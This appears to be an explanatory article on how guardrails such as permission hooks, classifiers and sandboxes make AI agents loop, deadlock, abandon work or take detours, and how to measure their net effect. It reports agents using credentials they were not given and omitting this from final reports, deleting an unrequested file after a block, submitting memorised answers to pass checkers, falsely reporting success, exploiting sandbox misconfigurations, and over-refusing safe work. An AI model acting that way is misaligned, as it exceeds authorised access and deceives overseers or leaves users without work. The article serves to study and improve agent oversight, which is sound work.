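# How Guardrails Cause AI Agents to Fail, and How to Measure Whether They Help Overall

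## What a guardrail does inside an agent's loop

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. The tools might be a command line, a file editor, a web browser or a payment service. Tool calls change things outside the conversation, so developers put checks between the model and its tools. A guardrail is any mechanism outside the agent's task that restricts, checks or redirects what the agent does.

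Guardrails stop some harmful actions, but they also make agents repeat blocked calls, take expensive detours, drop legitimate work or finish with wrong results. Developers want to know a guardrail's net effect, which is the harm it prevents minus the failures, new harms and costs it adds. Counting the harmful actions it stopped doesn't measure this, because a block also changes what the agent does next.

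### The loop

A language model on its own only writes text. The software around it, called the scaffold (or harness), turns some of that text into action. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues thirty decisions that such software has to make, drawn mostly from building one desktop harness. It describes the model's reply as "a request, not a decision", meaning that the scaffold determines whether to act on it.

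In an invented example, a user asks an agent to tidy a code repository by moving the loose scripts into one folder, updating any references to them, and checking that the tests still pass. The run goes like this.

1. The scaffold sends the model the user's request, its standing instructions, the list of tools and the history so far.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which is one proposed action, say `git mv deploy_demo.sh scripts/`.
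3. The scaffold puts the call through whatever guardrails it has and, if they allow it, runs it.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the history: some output, an error message, or a note that there was no output.
5. The model receives the longer history and chooses again, until it stops asking for tools or the run hits a limit on steps, time or money.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) writes the same loop in symbols. Given the user's instruction $u$ and a current state $s_i$, the model picks an action $a_i = \Delta(u, s_i)$. Running the action produces an observation $\omega_i$, and the agent builds its next state from that observation, $s_{i+1} = \Pi(\omega_i)$. A guardrail affects $a_i$, and when it blocks the action, it also determines $\omega_i$.

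### Where guardrails act

The easiest guardrail to add is a sentence in the prompt, such as "never force-push". It acts before the model chooses an action, and nothing enforces it. Joshi reports a small test of such an instruction on a small model with a harmless habit of writing its closing message twice. The duplicate appeared in 3 of 10 runs with no instruction, 5 of 10 with a sentence telling the model not to do it, and 0 of 10 once code in the display removed it. Ten runs are far too few to conclude that the sentence made things worse, but they do show that it failed to remove the habit.

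A permission hook is code in the scaffold that runs before a tool call and allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives an example. The agent proposes `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a directory and everything in it. The scaffold passes the command to a short script, which finds the text `rm -rf` and returns a denial. The scaffold then blocks the call and shows the model the reason. For a milder command such as `rm file.txt`, the script returns no decision, and the call still has to pass the ordinary permission checks. Because the script only matches text, it blocks the first command even in the many projects where the agent should delete a temporary build directory.

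Hooks can check more than text. In Wang and colleagues' system, a rule has a triggering event, a set of conditions and an enforcement. In their money-transfer example, the event is a proposed transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user.

Some scaffolds use a classifier, often a second language model, to read each proposed call and decide whether to allow it. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes such a model in Claude Code's auto mode, where it reviews actions in place of the person. A classifier can take into account things a text match cannot, such as whether the user asked for the action, but it adds delay and makes its own errors. Where a check runs matters as much as how well it judges. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review*, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain,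 output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer, and tool checks only on the tools that a developer has attached them to, so a harmful call in the middle of a chain can miss both the input and output checks.

A guardrail that requires human approval pauses the run. OpenAI's version records an interruption where the tool would have run and returns a saved state. The application approves or rejects the call, and the same run then resumes from that state. It is hard to say how carefully people review these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Perhaps nearly all of those requests were fine, or perhaps people had stopped reading them; the rejection rate doesn't show which. If a scheduled run asks for approval when nobody is present, it will wait forever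 unless the scaffold refuses the request. Joshi recommends that the scaffold do this and return a message saying that nobody was present.

The last type of guardrail is the limits that the operating system imposes on files, network access and privileges, usually through a sandbox around each command. These limits act latest, after the command has started, and they match paths and operations regardless of the command's purpose. They are also the hardest for the agent to recognize, because it sees an ordinary error such as "operation not permitted". Joshi points out that if the prompt has told the model it is not in a sandbox, the error looks like a fault in the machine.

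Most real agents stack several of these, and the order matters. Joshi's rule is to check outright prohibitions first, so that no permissive mode, hook, classifier or hurried click can override them. His own harness did not follow this order when he checked it. Because two or three layers might each have refused the same call, a log that records only "denied" does not show which of them to fix.

### What can follow a block

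A block is a guardrail's refusal to let a proposed call run. When a call breaks a rule, Wang and colleagues' system can end the run, ask the user whether to let the action proceed or stop the run, or carry out an action that the developer specified in advance. It can also give the model an observation saying which rule the call would violate. The model then plans a corrected action and continues the task.

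Joshi's list is longer because it covers every way a tool call can end, blocked or not. There are thirteen.

| Ending | What happened | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | The tool ran | Its output, or a note that there was none |
| Failed | The tool ran and reported an error | The error text |
| Malformed call | The scaffold could not read the call or find the tool | That nothing ran, why, and how to resend it |
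| Refused by a limit | The run reached its cap on calls, time or spending | That the call did not run, and to wrap up |
| Refused by an extension | A hook or plug-in vetoed it | The text of the veto (the run may also halt) |
| Refused by mode | The current permission mode rules it out | That it may try other tools and that the person decides |
| Refused by a guard | A built-in check fired, such as one against repeated calls | What the guard protects and what to do instead |
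| Refused by permission | A rule, a safety check or a person said no, or the session could not ask | Who refused, and that the call did not run |
| Request closed unanswered | The run stopped while an approval request was open | That nobody refused, so it may ask again |
| Interrupted | A stop came before the call began, or the tool aborted | One fixed sentence saying so |
| Discarded | The scaffold is retrying the reply that held the call | That the retry is the reason |
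| Not run, reply lost | The reply broke off or failed before the call started | A different sentence for each cause |
| Unknown after a crash | The process died before saving a result | That it must check before repeating |

Five of the thirteen are refusals, and a scaffold that records them all as "tool error" loses most of the information an investigator later needs. Even a careful scaffold will usually record a sandbox refusal as "failed", because from the scaffold's side the tool ran and returned an error.

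The last column matters most for what the agent does next. A bare denial indicates only that the call did not run, while a denial with feedback also includes the rule the call broke or what the guardrail would allow. Joshi holds that a bare "denied" encourages retries and workarounds. A workaround is another route to the same goal after a block, whether or not anyone would permit it. This is a builder's judgement, and he lists as an open question whether models retry a refused action written a different way. The mechanism is still plausible, because a bare denial gives the model little basis for doing anything except trying something else.

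### The denial becomes input

In the repository described earlier, a colleague accidentally deleted a live deployment script some months ago, so the team wrote a hook that denies any `mv`, `git mv` or `rm` command naming a file with "deploy" in its name. The agent now proposes to move `deploy_demo.sh`, an old demonstration script, as the user asked. The move is harmless, but the hook denies it without giving a reason.

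That is a mistaken block (in classifier terms, a false positive), because the action was harmless and authorised. The agent's history now contains a denial where an unguarded run would have had a successful move, and every later choice the model makes is based on that history. Suppose it tries plain `mv`, gets a second denial, and then uses the file editor, which the hook does not watch, to create a copy in the new folder. It updates the references, runs the tests and reports that it has finished. The repository now holds two copies of the script, one of them stale, which is roughly the problem the user wanted fixed. If the agent would have finished the job properly without the hook, this is an induced failure, meaning one that occurs with the guardrail and would not have occurred without it.

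Suppose that later in the same run the agent uses a shell redirect to write a file listing to `notes.txt`, overwriting notes that the user had never saved anywhere else. The hook checks only for moves and deletions, so it lets the redirect through. This is a missed harm (a false negative), meaning a harmful or unauthorised action that the guardrail allows. If the agent would have overwritten the notes without the guardrail too, the hook failed to prevent the damage but did not cause it. If the agent used the redirect only because of the earlier denials, the hook also caused the damage.

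Whether a block was mistaken is a separate question from whether it induced a failure. Many mistaken blocks add only one step, in which the agent asks the user for approval, gets it and goes ahead. A correct block can still induce a failure. If the agent had tried to delete the live deployment script, the hook would have been right to stop it, but the agent might then have abandoned the rest of the tidying, all of which was safe, authorised and possible. Abandoning that work would have been over-refusal. A reviewer can often tell whether a block was mistaken by looking at the call and what the user had authorised. Judging whether it induced a failure also requires estimating how the run would have gone without the block.

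Wang and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated household robot, using ten categories of hazardous task and one of safe tasks. With the rules on, the robot completed none of the hazardous tasks; without them, it completed up to 79% of those in the worst category. On safe tasks, the rules lowered completion from 58.62% to 54.26%, if the whole difference is due to them. They call that trade perhaps acceptable, and it may well be, but it would mean losing about one in thirteen of the safe tasks the robot would otherwise have finished. We can't tell from the two percentages alone how much of the drop is variation between runs.

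*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes one study of agents that carry out customer transactions. The guardrail blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The reviewers attribute this to agents looking for other unsafe routes, and they stress that the finding comes from a single study and needs replication. Without the completion rate for unguarded agents, we also can't tell how much of the shortfall the guardrail caused. Still, the direction of the result is what one would expect when a guardrail judges single actions while the agent keeps pursuing its goal.

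### An older version of the idea

Monitors that block or replace unsafe actions predate language-model agents. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes one, called a shield, for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The shield can sit before the learner and offer it only safe actions, or sit after it and replace any unsafe action it chooses with a safe one. The second arrangement works even if the learner has no information about the shield.

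The shield is computed in advance from a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of the environment. The calculation treats safety as a game against the environment and finds every state from which the shield can prevent a violation whatever the environment does. One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. Once the inlet valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds, and up to two litres may flow in each second while none flows out. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, even though it isn't full yet. The shield allows every action that the model shows to be safe, a property called minimum interference.

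Researchers are still working on shielding. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates building shields for small grid worlds. It compares training without a shield to training with shields of varying strictness, averaging five runs for each.

Very little of the 2017 guarantee carries over to an agent with a command line. Nobody has a formal model of "the user's repository and everything connected to it", so nobody can compute which calls are safe or prove minimum interference. The guarantee against deadlock is lost too. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, if the model of the environment is right, their shield leaves at least one permitted action at every step and supplies a safe action when every action the learner proposes is unsafe. A typical permission hook blocks a call without offering a substitute, and it can't check whether the agent has any permitted route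 left to the goal.

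## Recognising loops, deadlocks and workarounds after a block

After a block, the agent tries other actions to find out whether any permitted route to its goal remains, and these attempts often affect the final result more than the block does. Asking the user about the refusal delays the task by perhaps a minute, but an agent that uses its next forty calls trying to get past the same refusal can fail the whole task.

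### Reading a run from its first block

A reviewer should read the log forward from the first refusal, which in the invented repository run is the hook's denial of `git mv deploy_demo.sh scripts/`. Searching the log for "denied" can miss the first refusal, because a sandbox refusal may appear as "read-only file system" instead. The reviewer should copy both the proposed call and the exact text returned, because the agent chose its next step based on that text.

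The next step is usually one of five things.

| Response | What the record shows | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The same operation on the same target, perhaps worded differently | Had anything changed that could make it succeed? |
| Switch | Another tool or target, in pursuit of the same goal | Did the user or the policy permit the new route? |
| Ask | A question to the user or a request for approval | Was anyone there to answer? |
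| Stop | A final message and no further calls | Does the message report the block, and was safe work left undone? |
| Move on | Calls that serve a different part of the task | Did the agent come back, or tell the user that it had not? |

The repository agent first repeated the move with plain `mv` and then switched to the file editor, so one label for the whole run would lose information. It is better to record a response for every refusal and to note separately whether the run ended with a correct result, a wrong one, a report of unfinished work, or an exhausted budget. An exhausted budget usually results from many repeats or one long detour and is rarely itself a response to one block. The calls, tokens and minutes used between the first refusal and the end of the run give a rough upper limit on what the block added, since the agent would have used some of them anyway.

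The agent's closing message is poor evidence of how the run ended. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested four coding agents on small programming tasks, with and without a one-page file of coding rules in the repository, and scored the results with hidden tests. With the file, the score of OpenAI's Codex CLI fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported the task complete although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. It had read one of the rules strictly and added a requirement that the task did not mention. It had also written its own tests to match, and they all passed. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

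It is debatable whether Codex CLI was wrong, because the wording of the rules supports its interpretation, while the hidden tests follow Dhuri's interpretation. But its score fell when Dhuri added the file. He switched off the permission prompts and ran these tasks without a gate, so a reviewer who looks only for blocks would miss the failure.

### When repetition becomes a loop

Retrying once after a refusal is often sensible, because the agent may have mistyped something or hit a temporary fault. A reviewer can define a loop as three or more consecutive calls to the same refused tool. This threshold comes from *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026), which applied it to tools that fail rather than to calls that a guardrail blocks. The number three is a convention, so a reviewer can use four instead if they state it and apply it consistently.

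The definition needs some adjustment for an agent that works through a command line. Every command is a call to the same shell tool, so three different, reasonable commands in a row would count as a loop if each were refused. It is better to count attempts at the same operation on the same target, such as three attempts to move `deploy_demo.sh`. Requiring the attempts to be consecutive would miss an agent that reads a file between them. Reporting the total number of attempts per refused target alongside the number of loops catches that case.

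Iannillo and colleagues used a program placed between agents and their tools to inject faults into the tool calls. The tools used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. The researchers tested two open-weight models with three scaffolds on 25 tasks, repeating each combination three times, for a total of 450 runs with faults. Most of the faults were explicit errors that persisted for the rest of the run. The average task completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Loops occurred in 38 of the 450 runs, and the longest had twelve consecutive retries.

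They also classified what the agent did immediately after each of 1,302 faulty calls.

| Scaffold | Called a different tool | Called the same tool again | Made no further call and finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench planner | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| LangChain | 33% | 24% | 44% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 33% | 18% | 49% |
| All calls pooled | 57% | 21% | 22% |

The pooled row mostly describes the planner, which made 8.3 tool calls per run, compared with 2.5 and 1.9 for the other two scaffolds. The retry rate is about a fifth in every row, but the rates of switching to another tool and of finishing vary. All three scaffolds ran the same two models, so the software around the model probably accounts for much of this variation. Some of the planner's switches may not be reactions to the fault, because it issues several calls at once and may have planned the next call in the log before the fault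 occurred. The last column counts an agent as finishing whether it honestly reports a broken tool or makes up an answer.

A guardrail block calls for a different response than a fault. Retrying makes sense after a passing fault, but not when a fixed rule has blocked the action. Switching tools is nearly always fine when a tool is broken, but after a block it may be what the guardrail was meant to prevent. An agent has to tell blocks from faults to respond differently, and the models in this experiment were bad at that. In the reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, the model typically guessed that a parameter or format was wrong and retried with a small change, even when it had been denied access. It never identified a fault as permanent in that reasoning. One agent wrote that it might have a permission problem and could stop, then continued until it ran out of turns.

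Both models belong to OpenAI's gpt-oss family and are well behind the current frontier, so the rates may not hold for stronger models. Stronger models still seem likely to be confused, at least by bare denials, which give them no more information than they give weaker models.

### Deadlock

An agent in a loop could still make progress by doing something else, but a deadlocked agent has no sequence of calls permitted by the guardrail that leads from its current state to the goal. Only a person or a change to the rules can unblock a deadlocked run.

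Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, show how an ordinary sentence of company policy can cause a deadlock. Their system turns a written policy into rules for a gate in front of the agent's tools. A language model reads each clause and proposes rules, a program checks them, and the gate enforces those that pass without using a model again. They tested it on simulated customer service for an airline and a retailer. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation. From that clause, the model produced a rule that blocked every tool until authentication had succeeded, including the two customer lookup tools, which are the only way to authenticate anyone. If the gate had enforced this rule as written, no retail conversation could have succeeded.

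Suppose a rule blocks the tools in a set $T$ until a condition $c$ holds, and let $E(c)$ be the tools whose results can make $c$ true. If the agent has some of the tools in $E(c)$ but all of those are also in $T$, the rule blocks the only calls that could lift it. Enforcing the rule only on $T \setminus E(c)$ fixes this, because it frees the two lookup tools and keeps the rest of $T$ blocked. If the agent has none of the tools in $E(c)$, the condition can never come true and the rule must be removed. This happened when a frontier model, given the airline policy, wrote an authentication rule covering all 14 airline tools, although the airline has no tool for authentication.

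These defects are common enough to matter. Yu and colleagues tested a fixed pool of candidate rules with and without the checks. With all the checks on, every rule that passed could function. With none, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not. Some of these broken rules never fired and so blocked nothing, which means the counts include rules that did not cause deadlocks.

The check covers one rule at a time, so two rules that each pass it can still deadlock together if each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other's condition. Yu and colleagues built such a pair, and their system loaded it without reporting a problem. Detecting this kind of deadlock requires checking the whole rule set at once. That check would start with the tools that no rule blocks, work out which conditions they can satisfy, add the tools this releases, and repeat until no more can be added.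 Any tool not in the set by then is unreachable.

Sometimes an agent is blocked because only the user can supply the missing step. To test the gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, Yu and colleagues wrote a banking policy that at first required the user to confirm a change in a separate message. The simulated users in that benchmark send only one instruction, so the clause lowered success on harmless tasks, and the researchers replaced it. A related problem remained in the benchmark's office-chat tasks, where the gate blocked writes to any channel, person or web address that the user had not named. Success on harmless tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3% because many of those tasks depend on targets that the agent discovers by reading. A user who was present could have named the target and allowed the run to continue.

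A reviewer can tell a deadlock from a loop in a log by checking what would have lifted the refusal and whether the agent, or anyone it could reach, was able to do it. The number of repeats isn't enough to tell them apart, because an agent may keep repeating itself when it had a way to get past the refusal, and a well-behaved agent in a deadlock may stop after a single refusal.

### A retry after the approval has gone

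Yu and colleagues' gate also blocks an agent's retry of an approved change if the tool failed the first time. The gate uses up the user's confirmation when it admits the first call, whether or not the change succeeds, so the retry needs a new approval. Someone who doesn't know this rule could mistake the block for a malfunction.

Yu and colleagues defend this as a security property. They argue that a retry is a new act that needs its own authorisation, and that an agent retrying by itself can end up doing something far from what the user agreed to. Their reasoning is strong when the second call differs from the first, and fairly strong when the failure was ambiguous, since a payment that timed out may have gone through. It is weakest when the calls are identical and the tool clearly reported that nothing had happened, because the block then only makes the user approve the same action twice.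 A reviewer therefore needs to see the arguments of both calls and the error text to decide whether the block was mistaken.

This isn't a deadlock as long as the user is there to approve again. The gate returns the rule and the policy clause with each refusal, so the agent can see what is missing. In 250 airline runs, it refused 226 attempted changes, most of them for lack of confirmation. The share of tasks completed still rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, though the interval for the increase just includes zero. On retail, completion went from 52.4% to 50.2%, which is within noise. Among the changes the agents made, violations of the policy clauses the researchers could check fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail.

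So a guardrail can refuse hundreds of calls without reducing the number of tasks completed overall, partly because a policy violation in these simulations usually corrupts the database and fails the task anyway. The informative denials may also have helped, but Yu and colleagues did not run the same gate with bare denials, so we can't tell how much.

### What happens when nobody explains the block

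In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments. Their tool, Boundary-Bench, adds restrictions to Terminal-Bench, an existing benchmark of command-line tasks. They tested twelve model-scaffold pairs three times on each of the 89 tasks at each of three policy levels, for 9,612 runs in total. At the open level, the agent has full administrator rights, an unrestricted network and a writable file system. The middle level removes only the administrator rights. The strictest level also limits the network to a fixed list of 205 domains, makes the file system read-only outside a small working area, and closes the remaining routes to higher privileges.

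Nobody tells the agent about any of this. It sees each limit as an ordinary system error, so every block is the least helpful kind of bare denial.

Before comparing the levels, Davidovich and colleagues checked whether each task was still possible at the strictest one. They replayed the benchmark's own solutions, which still worked for 50 tasks, and wrote new solutions that complied with the policy for another 32. The remaining seven tasks had no compliant solution, so they are deadlocks from the start, even though each restriction is reasonable on its own. Six require the agent to write to a place that the policy makes read-only, and the seventh needs a file from a website outside the permitted list.

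The audit also found five checkers that were too specific. For example, they looked for a program in one conventional location when the task only required that the program work. Davidovich and colleagues widened them to accept the agent's own working area and applied the same checkers at every level. Two of the five repairs changed results, raising success at the strictest level from 0% to 80.6% on one task and from 0% to 19.4% on the other. With 36 runs per task, this means the original checkers had marked 36 successful runs in total as failures.

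The audit roughly halved the measured loss. Averaged over the twelve pairs, success on all 89 tasks with the original checkers fell by about 14 points between the open and the strictest level. On the 82 possible tasks with repaired checkers, it fell by 7.4 points. The rest of the apparent loss came from tasks that nobody could have finished and from checkers that tested the wrong place. The impossible tasks are still a drawback of the policy for anyone who needs that work done, but they are weak evidence of how well an agent copes with a block.

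These are the outcomes on the 82 possible tasks, as shares of all runs at each level.

| Policy level | Success | Timeout | Wrong solution | Early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| No administrator rights | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Strictest | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

Most of the loss, 5.6 of the 7.4 points, had already appeared at the middle level, so removing administrator rights did more damage than all the restrictions added afterwards. About 59% of the extra failures at the strictest level were timeouts and 37% were wrong solutions, but the mix depended on the scaffold and model. Almost all the extra failures from Codex with OpenAI's models were wrong solutions, while open-weight models in the Terminus-2 scaffold accounted for most of the extra timeouts.

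Davidovich and colleagues found no large rise in agents that give up quickly under restriction. This finding is narrower than their conclusion that agents do not give up more often. They count a failed run as an early stop only if its running time is among the shortest tenth for that task. An agent that works for twenty minutes, concludes that the policy rules out the task and explains this to the user would therefore count as a wrong solution.

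Success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked. On the 50 tasks where it still worked, success went from 73.8% to 71.8%, which is within noise. The two groups were about equally hard at the open level, so replaying known solutions under a proposed policy, before any agent runs, gives a useful forecast of where success will fall.

### What the detours cost

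Davidovich and colleagues found that successful runs also took 13% more time and used 14% more tool calls and 26% more tokens at the strictest level than at the open level, comparing runs by the same pair on the same task.

For a closer look, the researchers ran one agent, the small model GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex, 100 times on each of two tasks at each of the two extreme levels. The success rate stayed at about 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Median cost rose by factors of 2.9 and 3.0. The researchers read all 200 restricted runs and attributed 97% of the added cost to workarounds, in which the agent left the blocked path and produced what it needed some other way. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones. A team that tracked only the success rate would have missed the tripled cost of the first task. Two tasks and one agent are too few to establish a typical multiplier.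 Across all twelve pairs, the average was 2.59 on the 32 affected tasks and 1.14 on the other 50.

Agents differ greatly in how much their success rate falls and how much their cost rises. At the strictest level, on the full set of 89 tasks, Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21%.

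Much of Grok's extra spending went on tasks that could not be completed. Subtracting the published costs for the 82 possible tasks from those for all 89 gives the cost of one pass through the seven impossible ones. For Grok 4.5, that cost rose from $1.28 at the open level to $47.85 at the strictest, which accounts for about three-fifths of its total increase. For Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from $9.63 to $13.18. With three repetitions, one or two runaway runs could explain a good part of Grok's figure. Still, the persistence that rescues a possible task is very expensive on an impossible one, and an agent that receives denials without explanation has little evidence of which kind it is facing.

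Refusal logs can overstate how often agents loop, because programs that install software retry their downloads automatically, so one command from the agent can leave many refusals in the log. Davidovich and colleagues counted refusals only in the 2,051 runs at the strictest level with a complete record, since long transcripts exceeded the storage limit, and 675 of those runs contained at least one refusal. Runs that hit the network limit recorded 10.5 network refusals on average, and the researchers estimate that 62% of all network refusals were renewed attempts at a destination that had already been blocked. Because automatic retries may account for many of these, a count of loops should use the calls that the agent proposed rather than the refusals that a network filter recorded. Runs that hit a read-only file system or a missing privilege showed no renewed attempts. Agents may recognise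 those errors as final, or libraries may simply not retry them automatically.

On the 32 affected tasks, runs without any refusal passed 66.2% of the time and runs with at least one passed 46.7%. This gap does not show that refusals cause failures, because harder tasks lead to both more refusals and more failures. Refusal counts also miss the cases where an agent foresees a restriction and plans around it.

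Boundary-Bench tests only restrictions that the operating system applies to every program. Agents also meet other kinds of guardrail, such as a classifier that explains its verdict, which might produce quite different behaviour. Davidovich and colleagues also did not measure how much security the restrictions added, so their results cover the harm side of a net effect but not the benefit.

### When agents do stop

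In part of Dhuri's experiment, nearly every agent correctly gave up. He built five small repositories in which the approved service refuses the agent's request, while the documentation describes an older route that would finish the job but is marked "do not use". He tested three agents on each repository: Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. In 30 runs, 15 with a rules file and 15 without, a gate stood in front of the older route. All 30 ended with the agent stopping and reporting the refusal, though in one the agent first tried the older route and met the gate. In a further 15 runs, with a neutral file and no gate, 14 agents stopped and reported, and one sent a request to the older route, which accepted it.

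A 95% interval for fifteen out of fifteen still allows for about one run in five going the other way. The contrast with Boundary-Bench is nevertheless large, and differences in design could explain it. The documentation told Dhuri's agents that the remaining route was off limits, so stopping was correct. In Boundary-Bench nobody had ruled anything out, and 82 of the 89 tasks had a permitted solution, so carrying on was usually right. The measurements also differ, since Dhuri counted honest reports in the final messages and Davidovich and colleagues timed the runs.

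If that explanation is right, agents are reasonably good at stopping when the boundary is written down and the refusal is clear, but they persist when a refusal looks like another technical problem. Neither experiment tests this directly, because neither varied the explanation given to the agent while keeping the task and the restriction the same.

A reviewer should also check whether the agent or the model provider's own safety classifier ended the run, because a classifier stop can look like an agent giving up under the policy. In Boundary-Bench, provider classifiers ended 73 runs partway through. They intervened about as often at the open level (28 runs) as at the strictest (29 runs).

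### Permitted detours and unauthorised ones

A workaround can be what the user would want. If the team's hook blocks a shell command and the agent does the same harmless work with an approved tool, the only drawback is the delay. To judge whether a workaround is acceptable, a reviewer needs to know what the block was protecting, and whether the new route has the effect the block was meant to prevent or uses access that nobody gave the agent for this task. A route isn't acceptable just because it was technically open.

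In Boundary-Bench, the policy forbids exactly what the technical limits block, so any workaround that succeeds is permitted. The cost figures above therefore mostly reflect legitimate effort. An organisation might still object to some of that effort, such as bringing in unreviewed software, but the benchmark has no rule against it.

Dhuri's tasks separate what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do. In one set, the agent's own access token has expired or belongs to the wrong environment, and a much more powerful token lies in a file that the task doesn't need. OpenCode used the more powerful token in all 5 runs without a rules file and in 4 of 5 with a neutral one. When the rules file forbade using credentials not given for the task, the token never reached the service in 5 runs, although the gate blocked one attempt to use it. Claude Code and Codex CLI never used it. In three of the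 nine runs where OpenCode successfully used the token, its final message didn't mention doing so, so relying on those messages would have missed a third of the cases.

Across three of Dhuri's sets (the refused service, the destructive shortcut and a planted instruction), agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs behind the gate. All five were OpenCode runs, and all the attempts were blocked. Without the gate, agents sent such a request in 7 of 45 runs with the neutral file. The two rates don't measure the effect of the gate, because an error in Dhuri's run script meant that the runs with no file and those with the rules file were never done without the gate. Joshi left open whether models retry a refused action in a different form. In one of the five gated runs the agent did so, sending seven requests to the same forbidden route and changing the request after each refusal.

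A mistaken block can also lead an agent to cause harm that no one asked for. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, the gate blocked the agent from deleting the file the user wanted deleted. The agent then deleted a different file, which the gate allowed. Neither the user nor the attack instructions that the researchers had planted in the run called for this second deletion. This is a single case, but counting refusals would not have revealed the damage.

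Some workarounds skip the work. One of the seven impossible tasks in Boundary-Bench asks for a count from a dataset that the agent can't reach. Thirteen runs passed anyway by submitting the expected number, possibly from memory, because the checker looked only at the answer. Iannillo and colleagues found that the agent gave a plausible answer without properly using its tools in 27 runs with faults and 21 runs without. Since agents also do this when nothing blocks them, a block before an unsupported answer doesn't show that the guardrail caused it.

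Some guardrails end the task when they block a call. This prevents loops and further workarounds in that run, but every mistaken flag also ends the whole task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts by models to break out of a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic also ran monitors over the transcripts of recent evaluations. They found models using mistakes in how people had configured the sandbox, but no case in which a model broke through it to reach outside systems that it was not supposed to reach. When a restriction is missing, the transcript has no refusal to show where to start reading, so a search for unauthorised routes has to include runs that contain no block.

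## Recognising mistaken blocks and abandoned work

Loops and detours are wasteful either way, but what the team should change depends on whether the original block was correct. If the block was mistaken, the team should fix the guardrail. If it was correct, the guardrail doesn't need fixing, and a reviewer should ask why the agent didn't finish the rest of the task. For every block, reviewers should therefore judge whether the guardrail should have stopped the action and what legitimate work the agent left undone afterwards.

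### Labelling a block

A reviewer can label most blocks by asking what the user had authorised, what the action would have done, and whether a written policy forbids it. The reviewer should answer from the proposed call and the history up to that point. How the run ended is irrelevant, because a later mistake by the agent doesn't make an earlier block correct.

In the repository example, the request covered `deploy_demo.sh` and the move was harmless. If the team's written rule protects only live deployment scripts, the hook is broader than the rule, so the block was mistaken. If the rule forbids agents to move any file with "deploy" in its name, the same block was correct, because a user can't override the organisation's rule.

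| Did the request cover it? | Would it do harm? | Does the policy forbid it? | Label | What to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Mistaken block | The guardrail |
| Yes | No | Yes | Correct block, policy too strict for the task | The policy, or who does the task |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct block | Nothing |
| Yes | Yes | No | Correct block, gap in the policy | The policy |
| No | Either | Either | Correct block | Nothing in the guardrail |
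| The record doesn't show | | | Undecided | The logging |

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts similar questions to a language model that checks tool calls. The model is also asked what the action is based on, and human reviewers should ask this too. In one example, a user asks an agent to read a tweet, which contains an instruction to block four commercial websites on a company network, and the agent proposes to block them. The user authorised only reading the tweet, so a guardrail would be correct to stop the agent.

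At least two people should label the same blocks independently, because requests are often vague about what they cover. In *AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026), three reviewers judged 600 runs of a coding agent for unsafe actions and unfinished work. Before discussing their disagreements, they reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.87, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. That is high, but the reviewers could see from the logs which runs had the guardrail, and a bias they all shared would not lower the kappa. When labelling blocks, a team can reduce this bias by mixing in allowed calls and hiding the guardrail's verdicts from the reviewers, who will then also find some harmful calls that the guardrail allowed.

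Some blocks don't come from any rule. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes an experiment in which one provider's coding agent failed every task while three others succeeded at the first attempt. The experimenters had started that agent without permission to write files, and nobody was present to grant it, so the scaffold automatically denied the writes. The agent also wrote a file to its own scratch directory, which the checker didn't read, and reported success. The denials were mistaken blocks, because the experimenters wanted the agent to write files and no policy forbade it. If they had read only the scores, they would have published a false finding about another company's product.

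### Correct blocks under a policy that is too strict

The seven impossible tasks in Boundary-Bench show why the second row of the table needs its own label. Davidovich and colleagues took their restrictions from common enterprise settings and matched them to families of controls in NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. An ordinary organisation might well adopt these restrictions. If the policy makes a directory read-only, blocking an agent from writing to it is correct, even when the task can't be done any other way. In that case, the policy makes the task impossible.

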